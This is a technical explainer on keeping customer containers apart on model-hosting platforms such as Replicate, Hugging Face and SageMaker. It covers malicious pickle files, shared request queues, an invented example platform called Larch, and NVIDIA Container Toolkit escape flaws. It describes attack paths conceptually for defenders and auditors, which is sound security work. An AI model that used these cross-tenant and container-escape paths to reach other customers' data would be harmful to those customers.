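# Keeping customer containers out of the provider's internal network on machine-learning hosting platforms

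## How a model-hosting platform runs customer code

A model-hosting platform runs customers' machine-learning models on the provider's own machines, usually ones with graphics processors (GPUs). Anyone with permission can then send a model an input over the internet and get an answer back. Examples include Amazon's SageMaker AI, Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI), Hugging Face's Inference Endpoints, and Replicate. Replicate, a smaller company, announced in November 2025 that it was joining the network firm Cloudflare (Replicate, 2025). Some platforms also train models for customers.

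Each customer is a tenant, sharing machines or services with other customers. Tenants' code runs close to the services that operate the platform, such as the queue of incoming requests and the store of everyone's models. A tenant whose code can reach those services may be able to read, change or run something that belongs to another tenant, which is called cross-tenant access. In 2024, the cloud-security company Wiz reported ways to gain such access at Hugging Face, Replicate and the business-software company SAP. All three made fixes.

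### From upload to answer

A customer who has trained a model that enlarges images and wants to put it on Replicate first writes two files, as Replicate's *Push your own model* explains. One lists the software the model needs. The other contains Python code with a `setup` function, which loads the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), and a `predict` function, which turns an input into an output. Replicate's open-source tool Cog then packs the code, the weights and a small web server into a container image, the bundle from which a machine can start a container. A container is a packaged program with its own view of files, processes and network, but it shares an operating-system kernel with everything else on the host. The customer writes the files and builds the image on their own computer, then logs in and pushes the image to Replicate's registry, which stores container images.

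Other services do more of the building themselves. According to Hugging Face's *Deploy with your own container*, a customer of Inference Endpoints can name an existing image, and Hugging Face derives a new one from it that includes the model files. On Spaces, where Hugging Face hosts small applications, the customer only has to supply a Dockerfile, a list of build instructions that the provider's build machines carry out. Customer code can therefore run on the provider's machines before the application is deployed.

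On Replicate, an idle model has no running instances by default, so the image then waits for requests. When they come in, the control plane (the provider's services that schedule, configure and bill workloads) finds a machine for it. Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP all ran customer code on Kubernetes, an open-source system for running containers across many machines, when Wiz examined them. Each physical or virtual machine in a Kubernetes cluster is called a node. An agent on each node, the kubelet, receives instructions from the control plane and has the image fetched from the registry and the containers started. Fetching the image normally requires the provider's credentials. On Google's platform, for instance, customers can choose the account that runs their code but not the one that pulls images, according to Google Cloud's guide to custom accounts.

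The smallest unit that Kubernetes schedules is the pod, a group of one or more containers that share a network address. Providers use this to run a helper container of their own, called a sidecar, in the same pod as the customer's. On Replicate, a trusted process called director runs alongside the model, sends it instructions and communicates with the rest of the platform on its behalf.

Containers in a pod share an address because they share a network namespace, a Linux kernel feature that gives a group of processes its own network interfaces and connections. A Kubernetes namespace is a different thing, a label that groups objects in a cluster for naming and permissions, and it does not block network traffic by itself. A provider that says every customer has "a separate namespace" could mean either, so an auditor should ask which.

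Next, the model loads. On Replicate, the customer's `setup` function runs at this point. On SageMaker, according to AWS's *Custom Inference Code with Hosting Services*, AWS starts the machines the customer requested, copies the model files from storage into a directory the container can read, and runs the customer's container. AWS expects the container to run as root, the Linux user with full administrative rights. A process running as root inside a container does not automatically have root rights on the node, but it leaves more for the other layers of defence to stop.

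Replicate puts each request in a queue. According to Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*, an item in that queue in early 2024 contained identifiers for the model, the user's input, some data about the user, and a web address to notify when the prediction progresses. SageMaker handles requests more directly. AWS removes most of the request's headers and passes it to the web server in the customer's container, which has 60 seconds to respond. AWS then returns the result to the caller.

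What the customer's code can do depends heavily on the credentials it can reach. A service account is an identity for a program rather than a person. A Kubernetes service account lets a pod talk to the cluster's API server, through which people and programs control the cluster. A cloud service account gives access to services such as storage and databases. Google runs a prediction container under an account that it manages, and tells customers to rely on that account only for reading the model's files. A training container runs by default under a service agent that belongs to the customer's project, and customers who want narrower permissions have to attach their own account.

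A container may also be able to get credentials from the cloud's metadata service, an address that cloud machines can query for facts about themselves. The response often includes temporary credentials. Unless the provider prevents it, a pod can query the same address and obtain the identity of the node it runs on, as Wiz did at Hugging Face.

The table sets out who is responsible for what along the way. The details differ between providers.

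| Step | Whose code runs | On whose machine | With whose credentials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image build with Cog | Customer's, plus the build tool | Customer's | None of the provider's |
| Image build from a Dockerfile | Customer's build instructions | Provider's | Provider's, for writing to the registry |
| Upload to the registry | Build tool and registry software | Customer's, then provider's | Customer's login |
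| Scheduling and image pull | Provider's | Provider's | Provider's |
| Loading the model | Customer's, or a provider's engine reading the customer's files | Provider's | The container's service account, if it has one |
| Taking requests from the queue | Provider's, sometimes in the customer's pod | Provider's | Provider's |
| Computing the answer | Same as for loading | Provider's | Same as for loading |
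| Returning the answer | Provider's | Provider's | Provider's |

### Why a hosted model counts as a program

Some model files contain only numbers, but the most familiar way to save a model in Python, the pickle format, stores a small program along with them. As *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains, a pickle file is a sequence of instructions for a simple virtual machine built into Python. Some instructions create ordinary values such as numbers and lists. Others import a Python function by name and call it with arguments from the file. Legitimate software needs this because rebuilding a complicated object may require a function call. But the file's author picks the function, and the format doesn't limit the choice to harmless ones. The call happens during loading, before the model has made any predictions. The documentation for Python's *pickle* module warns, "Only unpickle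 data you trust."

The pickle format is still common. Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained pickle files in March 2025. According to Hugging Face's *Security & Compliance*, the platform scans uploads for malware and suspicious pickle content. But scanners of this type mostly look for functions on a list of known dangers, and Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners. Wiz found that in 2024 Hugging Face would run a pickle model even after flagging it as dangerous, because so much of the community still relied on the format.

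A stricter option is a loader that permits only a short list of safe functions. PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, has had one on by default since late 2024, but it doesn't work with every model. Out of 1,426 popular repositories with only pickle models, 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that this loader refused, and the maintainers of some libraries switch it off. Kellas and colleagues' loader builds a separate list for each library from the library's source code. It stopped all 84 malicious models in their tests, but failed to load about a fifth of the 252 benign ones. Restricted loaders can also have bugs. GitHub's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) describes a flaw in PyTorch's restricted loader that let a crafted file corrupt memory, which could lead to code execution.

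Pickle attacks would end if every customer switched to a format that holds only weights, such as Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022. Pickle files can call functions when they are loaded, but Safetensors has no instruction for doing so.

Customers would still have plenty of other ways to run code, including Python files that come with the weights. A researcher who invents a new kind of network layer has to ship code so that other people's software can use it, and the standard loading library will run that code if the user sets an option to trust it. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, counted 36,697 repositories with such code among the roughly 2.1 million on Hugging Face, or 1.74%. They went by tags and file names, so the count is approximate, and it covers all repositories, whereas the pickle figure above covers only popular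 ones. One of the repositories is DeepSeek-R1, among the best-known open models of 2025. Siddiq and colleagues also ran four model-file scanners on the repositories. None flagged anything in the code that runs at loading time, since these tools mainly inspect saved model files and not the Python next to them.

Customers can also run their own code through container images and training jobs, and neither requires any trickery. A container image is a program that the customer pays the platform to run. A customer of SAP AI Core, SAP's service for training and running models, submits a file that describes a training job, and the platform starts a pod to match. Wiz's *SAPwned* reports that its researchers could run any code they liked in such a pod "by design".

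The one real exception is a provider that accepts only weights in a format like safetensors, and only for model types that its own software already supports, so that all the code comes from the provider. The standard route on Inference Endpoints can come close to this. Hugging Face's *About Inference Endpoints* explains that Hugging Face launches a prebuilt container with a serving engine such as vLLM and downloads the chosen weights into it. A service limited to this route has a much smaller problem, mainly bugs in the software that reads the files. But Inference Endpoints also accepts customers' own containers, so the limits on the standard route don't keep customer code off the platform.

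The safe assumption for nearly any general-purpose platform is therefore that a tenant can run any code inside its container. Wiz has a commercial interest in saying so, but the people who build the platforms and tools agree. PyTorch's *Security Policy* begins its advice on safe use with "Pytorch models are programs". *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, by the Replicate staff members nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, describes taking code from users and running it in production as a big part of Replicate's business. Inspecting uploads is still worth doing because it catches careless attackers and protects people who download the models, but platforms cannot rely on it to keep tenants apart.

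### What sits on the internal network

A platform needs a good many services that customers never see, and containers can often reach them over the network unless something blocks the way. The usual ones are these:

- Request queues, which hold customers' inputs and the details of where to send the answers.
- Registries and other stores for container images and software packages. Anyone who can write to one can change what other customers, or the provider, will run next.
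- Log stores, which collect output from the platform's services and often from customers' pods. They may also hold the cloud keys they use to reach their own storage.
- File shares with training data, code and finished models, sometimes with one folder per customer on the same share.
- Deployment tools that install software on the cluster. An older version of Helm, a popular one, included a server that by default required no login, and a program that could reach it could start new pods with very high privileges.
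- Cluster interfaces: the Kubernetes API server, the kubelet's own interface on each node, and configuration servers for the network proxies that run as sidecars.

Wiz found most of these on SAP AI Core's internal network, several of them without any login. Engineers often treat the internal network as trusted, and some software is designed on that assumption, so a missing login is rarely an oversight in one product. PyTorch's features for spreading a training job over several machines, for example, do not check who is connecting and will execute any work they receive. PyTorch's developers state this openly and tell users to keep those features off untrusted networks. That advice is sound for a company that trains its own models in its own cluster, but a hosting platform already runs strangers' code inside its network.

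### Three events that reports run together

Customers run their own code on a model-hosting platform, so "remote code execution" there can describe normal use of the product. The phrase often appears near the top of write-ups of flaws in these platforms. In most of computing, it refers to a serious breach in which an outsider makes a company's server run commands. Wiz had not yet breached anything when it uploaded a container to Replicate and ran commands inside it.

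The boundary fails when customer code reaches something the provider meant to keep from it. At Replicate, this was a request queue that served many customers. It could also be a log store or a deployment tool, or the node itself, if the code escapes its container and takes control of it.

Harm occurs when one tenant reads or changes what belongs to another. Wiz demonstrated this at Replicate by altering a queued request that belonged to a second account of its own and receiving that request's input and output. A boundary failure does not always cause such harm, since some internal services hold nothing that matters to other customers. It still needs repair, because other services that the container can reach may hold something that does.

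Separating these events also helps in judging how strong a claim is. It is easy to show that code runs in a container, and researchers have usually reached the internal service themselves, which the provider can confirm. The harm is more often inferred. Responsible researchers stop at accounts they own, so Wiz was extrapolating from one test account and a shared queue when it wrote that the flaw would have exposed the prompts and results of all Replicate's customers. The extrapolation seems reasonable given the technical account, and Replicate's staff accepted that a malicious model could have reached sensitive data. But nickstenning and colleagues also found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

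### Why providers share machines

Most of these dangers would shrink if every customer had separate machines, a separate queue and a separate network. Customers share them mainly because of the cost of GPUs, especially idle ones.

Suppose a model receives 200 requests a day and needs six seconds for each, so it runs for 20 minutes a day. A GPU reserved for it around the clock would be idle 98.6% of the time, and each hour of useful work would cost 72 times the GPU's hourly price. In general, if a GPU is in use for a fraction *u* of the time paid for, each hour of useful work costs 1/*u* times the hourly price. Pooling many such customers on the same machines raises *u*, because their requests arrive at different times.

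Switching the machine off between requests removes only part of the cost of idle time. A new instance has to download and load the weights before it can answer, which makes the first user wait if the model is large. Replicate therefore keeps an instance running for a few minutes after its last request, and those minutes still cost money.

Replicate's *Billing* explains that what customers pay for depends on the product. Customers of public models share a pool of hardware and a queue, and pay only while the model is processing their requests, not while it is setting up or idle. Most private models run on dedicated hardware, and their owners pay for every minute an instance is online. Some customized versions of popular models, even private ones, run on a shared pool that already has the base model loaded, and their owners pay only for active time.

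Replicate tells customers that a well-tuned deployment, with its own instances and queue, usually costs only marginally more than a public model, because a busy GPU has little idle time to pay for. Sharing makes a big difference to the bill only for customers with small or irregular demand. "Dedicated hardware" on a price list mainly refers to billing and waiting times. A private model with its own GPU may still come from the same registry as other customers' models, depend on the same control plane and sit on the same internal network.

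The number of small customers running their own code is likely to grow. Cloudflare (2026) wrote in April that the overwhelming majority of traffic on its model-hosting service came from dedicated instances for large customers with custom models, but that it was working on letting anyone package a model with Cog and run it there.

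## Listing what tenants share and finding single points of failure

Keeping tenants apart starts with two lists. The first covers every interface that customer code can reach from where it runs, such as the node's kernel and GPU driver, the network, attached storage, the metadata service and the machines that build images. The second covers every component that serves more than one tenant, whether or not customers are supposed to reach it. A request queue may belong on both lists, while a database of performance measurements may belong only on the second unless the provider gives customers a dashboard that reads from it.

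### The PEACH framework

Wiz published a method for this kind of review, called PEACH, in late 2022, after its researchers and others had found a series of flaws that let one cloud customer reach another's data. *Introducing PEACH, a tenant isolation framework for cloud applications* criticizes the industry for having no common terms for tenant isolation and no baseline for what a provider should do. The name stands for five things to check, but the reviewer has some work to do first.

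In the procedure from Wiz's *Modeling Tenant Isolation*, the reviewer first maps the customer-facing interfaces. The reviewer then rates the complexity of each, because Wiz treats complexity as a predictor of flaws. For example, a data-entry form is relatively simple and a database client is complex. The reviewer also notes whether tenants share each interface or have their own copies.

The next step is to record whether the copies are separated by physical machines, virtual machines on shared hardware, containers or, for data in a shared store, a different key for each tenant. Resilient Cyber's *Troublesome Tenants*, a summary of Wiz's white paper on PEACH, classes all four as primary boundaries, which a provider may use on their own. Dividing up the network and restricting each tenant's permissions are secondary boundaries, to be used only alongside a primary one.

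The five letters then measure how well the provider has built the boundary. Wiz illustrates them with ChaosDB, a flaw in Microsoft's database service Azure Cosmos DB that it disclosed in August 2021. Customers could run code in a notebook, a web page for writing and running programs. Wiz found a gap under every letter, even though, as far as it could tell, each notebook ran in a container inside a virtual machine, which looks like strong isolation.

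- Privilege: tenants and hosts have only the permissions they need, and no tenant can read or write another's data without approval. In Cosmos DB, a tenant's virtual machine had access to a shared administrator certificate.
- Encryption: each tenant's data has its own key, both in storage and in transit, and only the tenant and the control plane hold the secret that encrypts the tenant's logs. Cosmos DB used a shared key to encrypt the tenants' access keys.
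- Authentication: traffic between a tenant and the control plane uses a key or certificate unique to that tenant, and the receiving side validates it. Cosmos DB failed to validate a self-signed certificate, meaning one that no outside authority vouches for.
- Connectivity: hosts cannot connect to each other by default, and they also refuse incoming connections, in case an attacker has removed the limits on another host. Tenants can contact only approved destinations. Cosmos DB enforced its network rules only inside the container, where Wiz's researchers could change them once they had gained administrator rights.
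- Hygiene: the environment contains no stray credentials, software or logs that would help an attacker move on. Cosmos DB tenants could get at certificates and keys unrelated to their own work.

Wiz did this analysis on a flaw it had already found. The five headings clearly fit the failure, but a review that caught such a flaw in advance would be stronger evidence.

Whether tenants may share a component depends on the interface and the boundary around it. According to Wiz's *Improving Tenant Isolation*, well-hardened virtual machines are enough for an interface of any complexity. Containers are usually enough for a simple interface, but not on their own for a more complex one. Resilient Cyber quotes a stricter line from the white paper, that a single application-level boundary around a non-simple interface "should be assumed breachable". In that case, the provider needs a second, independent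 boundary, for instance one of a different type, so that a single flaw doesn't open both.

If a shared component doesn't isolate tenants well enough, the provider can simplify its interface, strengthen or add a boundary, or give each tenant or region its own copy. Copies cost money and need maintenance, so Wiz advises duplicating complex components before simple ones and warns against separating tenants more than the service needs.

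A container that runs a customer's own code is about as complex as an interface can get, and a model-hosting platform can hardly simplify it unless the provider accepts only weights. By Wiz's rule, then, ordinary containers aren't enough on their own to separate tenants on most such platforms.

PEACH deals only with cross-tenant access, and Wiz's *Resources* presents it as one part of a broader threat-modelling process. PEACH also starts at the customer's interface and follows untrusted data inwards. A reviewer who works only in that direction can miss things that customers never touch, such as a key that the provider's engineers use to log in to every machine.

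### Assuming that each control has failed

Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) give a blunter test in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, written for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates GPU rental companies. They call a design bad if a single mistake can immediately expose one tenant's data to another. The mistake might be an unpatched known flaw or a wrong setting on the provider's side.

The test assumes that hostile code is running as root in one tenant's container and that one control has failed completely. For example, a network rule has no effect, or the attacker has the password. The reviewer lists everything the code can now reach, including any credentials and what those credentials open, stopping at the next control that still holds. If the code can reach another tenant's data before a working control stops it, the failed control is a single point of failure. The reviewer then restores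 that control and repeats the test with the next one.

It helps to record how many tenants each failure exposes. By the definition above, one exposed neighbour is enough to make a design bad, but Nanos and colleagues end their article with a narrower rule, which forbids single points of failure that expose all of a provider's users. A flaw that exposes ten tenants and one that exposes three hundred both need fixing, but the second is probably more urgent.

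The test is stricter about virtual machines than Wiz's PEACH framework. Nanos and colleagues consider it bad design to separate tenants on shared hardware with virtual machines alone, though not as bad as relying on containers. PEACH would accept the same arrangement if the provider had hardened it well. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation*, part of a reference design for GPU clouds, treats sharing physical machines as a trade-off between utilisation and isolation.

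The single-mistake test is more useful for ranking what to fix than for passing or failing a platform, because nearly every shared platform would fail it if it were applied literally. There is usually a hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) or a login service whose failure would expose other tenants. vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) points out that every isolation layer has a history of published flaws. vCluster has an interest in the subject because it sells software for dividing Kubernetes clusters among tenants, but the point is hard to dispute.

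### A worked inventory

Larch is an invented platform with 300 customers and a single Kubernetes cluster. Each customer's containers run in their own Kubernetes namespace, and about ten customers share each node. Customers cannot access the Kubernetes API. A sidecar in each pod fetches requests from a central queue. The default-deny network rules block all traffic except what Larch explicitly allows.

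| Shared component | Boundary between tenants | Who or what enforces it | What its failure exposes | Next barrier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Node kernel | Container isolation | The kernel itself | Every pod on the node, so about ten tenants | None |
| Pod network | Default-deny rules | Network plugin on each node | Open ports on other tenants' pods and on internal services | Logins, on the services that have them |
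| Kubernetes API server | Permissions for each Kubernetes namespace | API server | All tenants' settings and stored secrets | Network rule that keeps customer pods away from the server |
| Request queue | Each sidecar takes only its own tenant's requests | Sidecar, with one password for the whole queue | All tenants' inputs and outputs | None |
| Image registry | Separate write access for each customer | Registry | Images that other tenants will run next | Check of the owner's signature before an image starts |
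| File share with models | Each pod sees only its tenant's folder | Kubelet, which attaches the folder | All tenants' files, in encrypted form | A separate encryption key for each tenant |
| Log store | Filter on each customer's dashboard | Dashboard, with a token that can read everything | All tenants' logs | None |
| Cluster DNS, which turns names into addresses | None | Nobody | Names of other tenants' services | Network rules |

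The kernel, the queue and the log store fail the test outright. The queue resembles the one Wiz reached at Replicate. The log store has the same fault as a monitoring system where Nanos and colleagues found that one token could read every tenant's data. Either failure exposes all 300 customers. Larch could fix both by giving each tenant its own credential and having the queue and the log store check it.

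The kernel row looks better, with ten tenants exposed, but an attack could reach more than those ten. Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy* warns that a skilled attacker who has escaped onto a node could use the permissions of the kubelet, or of other pods there, to reach workloads on other nodes. Giving each tenant its own nodes doesn't rule this out, because the tenants normally still share the API server. Under NVIDIA's stricter design, tenants with access to the Kubernetes API must not share a cluster, and each worker virtual machine belongs to one tenant and one cluster.

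The DNS row lists no boundary because the cluster's DNS service answers lookups across all Kubernetes namespaces by default. Learning service names does limited harm by itself, but an attacker can use the names to find services to target.

The five rows with a next barrier need a second look, because two barriers may depend on the same thing. The table therefore lists the boundary and its enforcer in separate columns. Shostack + Friends, a threat-modelling consultancy, observes that people use the word "boundary" loosely for a place, for the policy that should apply there and for the system that enforces it. An assessor can look down the enforcer column for anything that appears twice or relies on something in another row.

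On Larch, the network plugin applies its rules through the node's kernel. An attacker who escapes a container and controls the kernel can switch off that node's rules, including the one that protects the API server. The file share is also exposed, because the node must hold the encryption keys of the ten tenants whose pods it runs. One kernel flaw therefore weakens four other rows, if DNS is counted.

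Larch also has a shared cause of failure that isn't in the table. Its engineers generate every tenant's permissions and network rules from one configuration template. If an edit to the template mixes up the tenants' labels, both barriers in front of the API server can fail at once for every tenant. Nanos and colleagues include a real equivalent in their list of bad designs, in which shared Helm charts (the templates Helm uses to install software) control services for a whole cluster.

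A single credential can be a single point of failure, whether it is a monitoring token, an administrator certificate or a login key. On one cluster that Nanos and colleagues tested, the provider's own key gave root access to every machine.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose the permissions in front of Larch's API server fail in 5% of years and the network rule fails in 4%. These and all later figures are illustrative. If the two failures are independent, the chance that both happen in a given year is 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.2%, or about once in 500 years.

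Now add a 1% yearly chance of a template error that breaks both barriers. If *a* and *b* are the chances of the separate failures and *c* is the chance of the shared cause, the total is

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *a* × *b* = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.002 ≈ 0.012,

or about 1.2%. The risk is now six times as high, and the template accounts for more than four fifths of it.

A third barrier hardly helps if it comes from the same template. With a 5% failure rate of its own, it would lower the total failure rate only to about 1.0%. Halving the chance of a template error instead, perhaps by having a second engineer review every change, would lower the total to 0.7%.

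The 0.2% estimate depends on how long faults last. It is too high if the provider repairs each fault within a day, because two faults in the same year will rarely overlap. It is too low if faults go unnoticed for years. Nanos and colleagues found one shared cluster where all the software was at least two years out of date. Attackers also make failures less independent, because someone who gets through the first barrier will then attack the second.

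A platform has many paths between tenants, and an attacker needs only one, though every barrier on that path has to fail. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* calls this an "OR-of-ANDs" structure. If eight independent paths each have a 0.2% chance of opening in a given year, the chance that at least one opens is 1 − 0.998⁸, or about 1.6%. If one of the eight instead has a single barrier that fails in 5% of years, the total rises to 6.3%, so finding that path matters more than improving the other seven.

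### Keeping the inventory accurate

An inventory like Larch's lists only what one assessor knew about the platform on one day, and engineers keep changing the platform. Wiz calls the growing gap between design and reality "isolation drift" and recommends automatic tests, plus a review at the design stage and again before every major release. A platform that changes several times a day can drift a long way between major releases.

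Software can generate a good part of the list instead. A script that queries the Kubernetes API every night can report which nodes run pods from more than one tenant, which namespaces lack network rules, what each service account may do and which pods have the same secret. The cloud provider's access settings show who can read each storage bucket. Network traffic records are especially useful because they show which internal addresses customer pods have contacted, which may reveal a service that nobody thought to list. The hosting provider can compare each night's output with the approved inventory and investigate the differences.

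Resilient Cyber suggests storing the intended configuration in files that software uses to set up the platform, so that engineers make fewer changes by hand. This reduces drift, but it also means that more of the platform shares a template.

Generated lists show settings, which may not be in effect. According to the Kubernetes documentation, Kubernetes accepts network rules even when the installed network plugin doesn't support them, but the rules then do nothing. The nightly report can therefore show a complete set of rules when nothing is blocking traffic.

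An assessor also can't learn everything from software. SemiAnalysis has an automated audit tool, but it covers only what a customer can see, so the firm interviews providers and their customers about the architecture. An assessor who looks for two tenants on one machine, for example, may overlook a machine that passes from one tenant to the next. vCluster tells operators to check whether they set up such machines from scratch for each tenant. Rating an interface's complexity also takes judgement. A second assessor helps with both problems, as does asking the engineers on call which single credential they would least like to lose.

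## Choosing what separates tenants on a machine

On Larch, about ten tenants share a node, and only its kernel separates them. A provider can put a stronger barrier between tenants or give each one its own node. Either change costs money, mostly for GPU time that nobody uses.

### Six options

Ordinary containers are the weakest common option. Their system calls (requests to the operating system) go straight to the shared kernel, and so do their GPU requests, because the GPU driver runs as part of the kernel. A single flaw in the kernel or the driver can let a tenant take over the whole node. Containers are still popular because they start quickly, work with any GPU the host supports and let several tenants take turns on one GPU. When Wiz investigated model-hosting companies, it found that different customers' containers often shared a GPU.

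gVisor, an open-source project that began at Google, puts a process of its own between the container and the kernel. As gVisor's *GPU Support* explains, this process handles the container's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the real kernel. A filter blocks all others, which puts most kernel flaws out of reach. Google's Cloud Run and DigitalOcean's App Platform run arbitrary customer code this way, according to gVisor.

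gVisor offers weaker protection for GPU work because it passes supported GPU commands to the host's NVIDIA driver with very little checking. This keeps the overhead negligible, but gVisor's developers warn that it is "much less effective" against flaws in the driver. Its GPU support is also limited to selected GPUs and driver versions, because NVIDIA can change the command format between releases.

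A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a tenant who takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor. Some tools make virtual machines small enough to start one for each workload. One is Firecracker, which Amazon developed for AWS Lambda and Fargate. Its developers left out unnecessary devices to shorten start-up time and leave less to attack. Firecracker has had no way to attach a GPU. A contributor, ShadowCurse (2026), has written code to add this, but the proposal was still open in June 2026. The proposed code also doesn't support snapshots of a machine with a device attached, so a platform couldn't save a machine with its model already loaded and restore it when a request arrives.

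Kata Containers, another open-source project, runs each Kubernetes pod in a small virtual machine and supports GPUs. NVIDIA's *Deploy with Kata Containers* describes a setup in which the GPU driver runs inside the tenant's virtual machine and the host must not have one. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the driver therefore gains control only of that virtual machine's kernel, which no other tenant shares. The drawback is that NVIDIA requires all of a node's GPUs to go to one virtual machine. Kata Containers' *NVIDIA GPU passthrough and Kata QEMU*, a guide to virtual machines with encrypted memory, also lists a mode with one GPU per pod.

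Full virtual machines boot a general-purpose operating system and take longer to start than small ones. Small ones have less code to attack, so full ones aren't clearly a stronger boundary, but they give a provider more ways to attach GPUs. Providers usually use passthrough, which gives a virtual machine direct control of a physical device. According to OpenStack's *Attaching physical PCI devices to guests*, only one guest can use a device that is passed through whole. Some devices can appear as several smaller ones, which the provider can assign to different guests.

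A dedicated node runs only one tenant's pods, so a container escape there doesn't reach any other tenant's pods. The node may be a virtual or physical machine. When Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described Microsoft's Azure Container Instances in 2021, the service ran each customer's containers on dedicated virtual machines, but these machines were nodes in Kubernetes clusters that served many customers.

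The strongest option is a separate physical machine for each tenant, often called bare metal. Tenants then don't share a hypervisor, though they usually still share a network, storage and the provider's control plane. Nanos and colleagues report that the leading AI labs rent GPUs this way and generally give the provider's staff read-only access to the labs' systems.

The start-up times in the table are rough and leave out loading the model, which can easily take longer than everything else.

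| Option | What tenants still share | Start-up | GPU support | What can stand idle | Users in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary containers | Kernel, GPU driver, sometimes the GPU | About a second | Full | Very little | Some GPU rental companies |
| gVisor | GPU driver, and the kernel through a narrow interface | About a second | Selected NVIDIA GPUs and drivers | Very little | Google Cloud Run, DigitalOcean App Platform |
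| Small virtual machines | Hypervisor and physical machine | Seconds | Kata: whole GPUs. Firecracker: none as of June | Rest of the GPU, or of the node | AWS Lambda and Fargate, without GPUs |
| Full virtual machines | Hypervisor and physical machine | Up to a few minutes | Whole GPUs, or parts where the hardware allows it | Rest of the virtual machine | GPU rental companies that run customers' containers inside them |
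| Dedicated nodes | Control plane, plus the hypervisor if nodes are virtual | Minutes, unless a node is waiting | Same as for the node | Rest of the node | Providers that use vCluster's Private Nodes |
| Separate physical machines | Network, storage, provider's control plane | Many minutes if the provider reinstalls the machine | Full | Rest of the server | Leading AI labs |

Idle capacity has the largest effect on cost. Suppose 60 tenants are active at once, each uses a quarter of a GPU, and a server has eight GPUs. If containers can share GPUs, the work fits on 15 GPUs, or two servers. If every tenant gets a virtual machine with a whole GPU, the provider needs 60 GPUs, or eight servers. If every tenant gets a physical server, the provider needs 60 servers with 480 GPUs, and only about 3% of that capacity is used. A tenant that can fill eight GPUs leaves none of them idle, which is one reason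 bare metal suits large AI labs better than people who want to host one small model.

### Why GPUs weaken containers

To use a GPU, a container needs the GPU's device files and the matching driver libraries inside it. Customer code must not have the rights to put them there, so a privileged program on the host does it. On platforms with NVIDIA hardware, that program is usually the NVIDIA Container Toolkit.

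According to Wiz, the toolkit adds a hook to the container's definition. The hook is a program that the host runs during start-up, after creating the container's separate view of files and processes. The host applies the remaining restrictions and starts the customer's program only after the hook has attached the GPU devices and libraries.

For a short time, before all of the container's restrictions are in force, the hook runs with high privileges on the host and works among files that the customer chose. If the image can influence what the hook does, the customer can influence the host. An attacker needs only the ability to choose an image, which many model-hosting platforms sell as part of their service.

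Wiz reported the flaw CVE-2024-0132 to NVIDIA on September 1, 2024. CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) classes it as a time-of-check/time-of-use flaw, in which a program checks something and then uses it after it has changed. The toolkit checked that certain file paths in the image stayed inside the container, then attached the files one after another. Attaching one file could change where the next path led, so a path that had passed the check could then point to the host. An attacker could read the host's entire file system and, with one more step, take control of the machine.

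NVIDIA released a fix on September 26, but it was incomplete. The bypass is tracked as CVE-2025-23359, and NVIDIA released a second fix in version 1.17.4. Wiz advises operators to leave on the setting that stops the toolkit from mounting libraries from the customer's image.

CVE-2025-23266 had a simpler cause. Container images can set environment variables, named values that programs read when they start. One of the toolkit's privileged hooks inherited these variables, including some that determine what code a program loads, so a customer could make the hook run their own code on the host. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) attributes the flaw to a lack of restrictions on these variables. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, Wiz researchers reported it at the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin in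 May 2025, and NVIDIA published its bulletin on July 15. The fix keeps such variables from reaching the hook. Operators who could not upgrade immediately could disable the hook.

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* describes yet another time-of-check/time-of-use flaw in the toolkit, which INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) dates to July 1, 2026.

| Flaw | Cause | Affected toolkit versions | Fixed in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
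| CVE-2024-0132 | File paths in the image could change after the check | Up to 1.16.1 | 1.16.2, incompletely |
| CVE-2025-23359 | Way around the first fix | Up to 1.17.3 | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | Hook inherited variables from the image | Up to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | Something could change between check and use | Up to 1.19.0 | 1.19.1 |

Many clusters install the toolkit through another NVIDIA product, the GPU Operator, which has its own version numbers. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-23359*, CVE-2024-0132 affected the operator up to version 24.6.1 and was first fixed in 24.6.2, while the bypass affected it up to 24.9.1. For CVE-2025-23266, the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) lists versions up to 25.3.0, but Wiz lists versions up to 25.3.1. Wiz's higher number may be a mistake, because its repair instructions are for versions before 25.3.1. An auditor can avoid this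 discrepancy by checking the toolkit's version on each node.

Changing the configuration is a poor substitute for updating. The 2024 flaw did not affect systems that used the Container Device Interface, a newer standard for describing devices to containers. But in toolkit versions before 1.17.5, the 2025 flaw affected only systems that used that interface. A provider that adopted it to avoid the 2024 flaw and then stopped updating would have been exposed to the 2025 one.

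Adding gVisor does not reliably solve this either. Wiz confirmed that CVE-2024-0132 could expose host files inside a gVisor container, because the toolkit runs on the host. Going from there to full control required changes to the attack on some Linux distributions. NVIDIA's Kata setup avoids this weakness because the operator doesn't deploy the toolkit on those hosts.

### What the escape opened at three providers

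An attacker who escapes a container lands on the node, where the damage they can do depends on what the provider left there. Wiz could compare providers because the same flaw, CVE-2024-0132, worked at many of them. *Breaking Out of The AI Cage* (2025), Black Hat's summary of a talk by Wiz researchers at its security conference, reports that they tested "all major AI platforms" and that every one was susceptible. The escape was enough to prove access to other tenants' data in only some cases.

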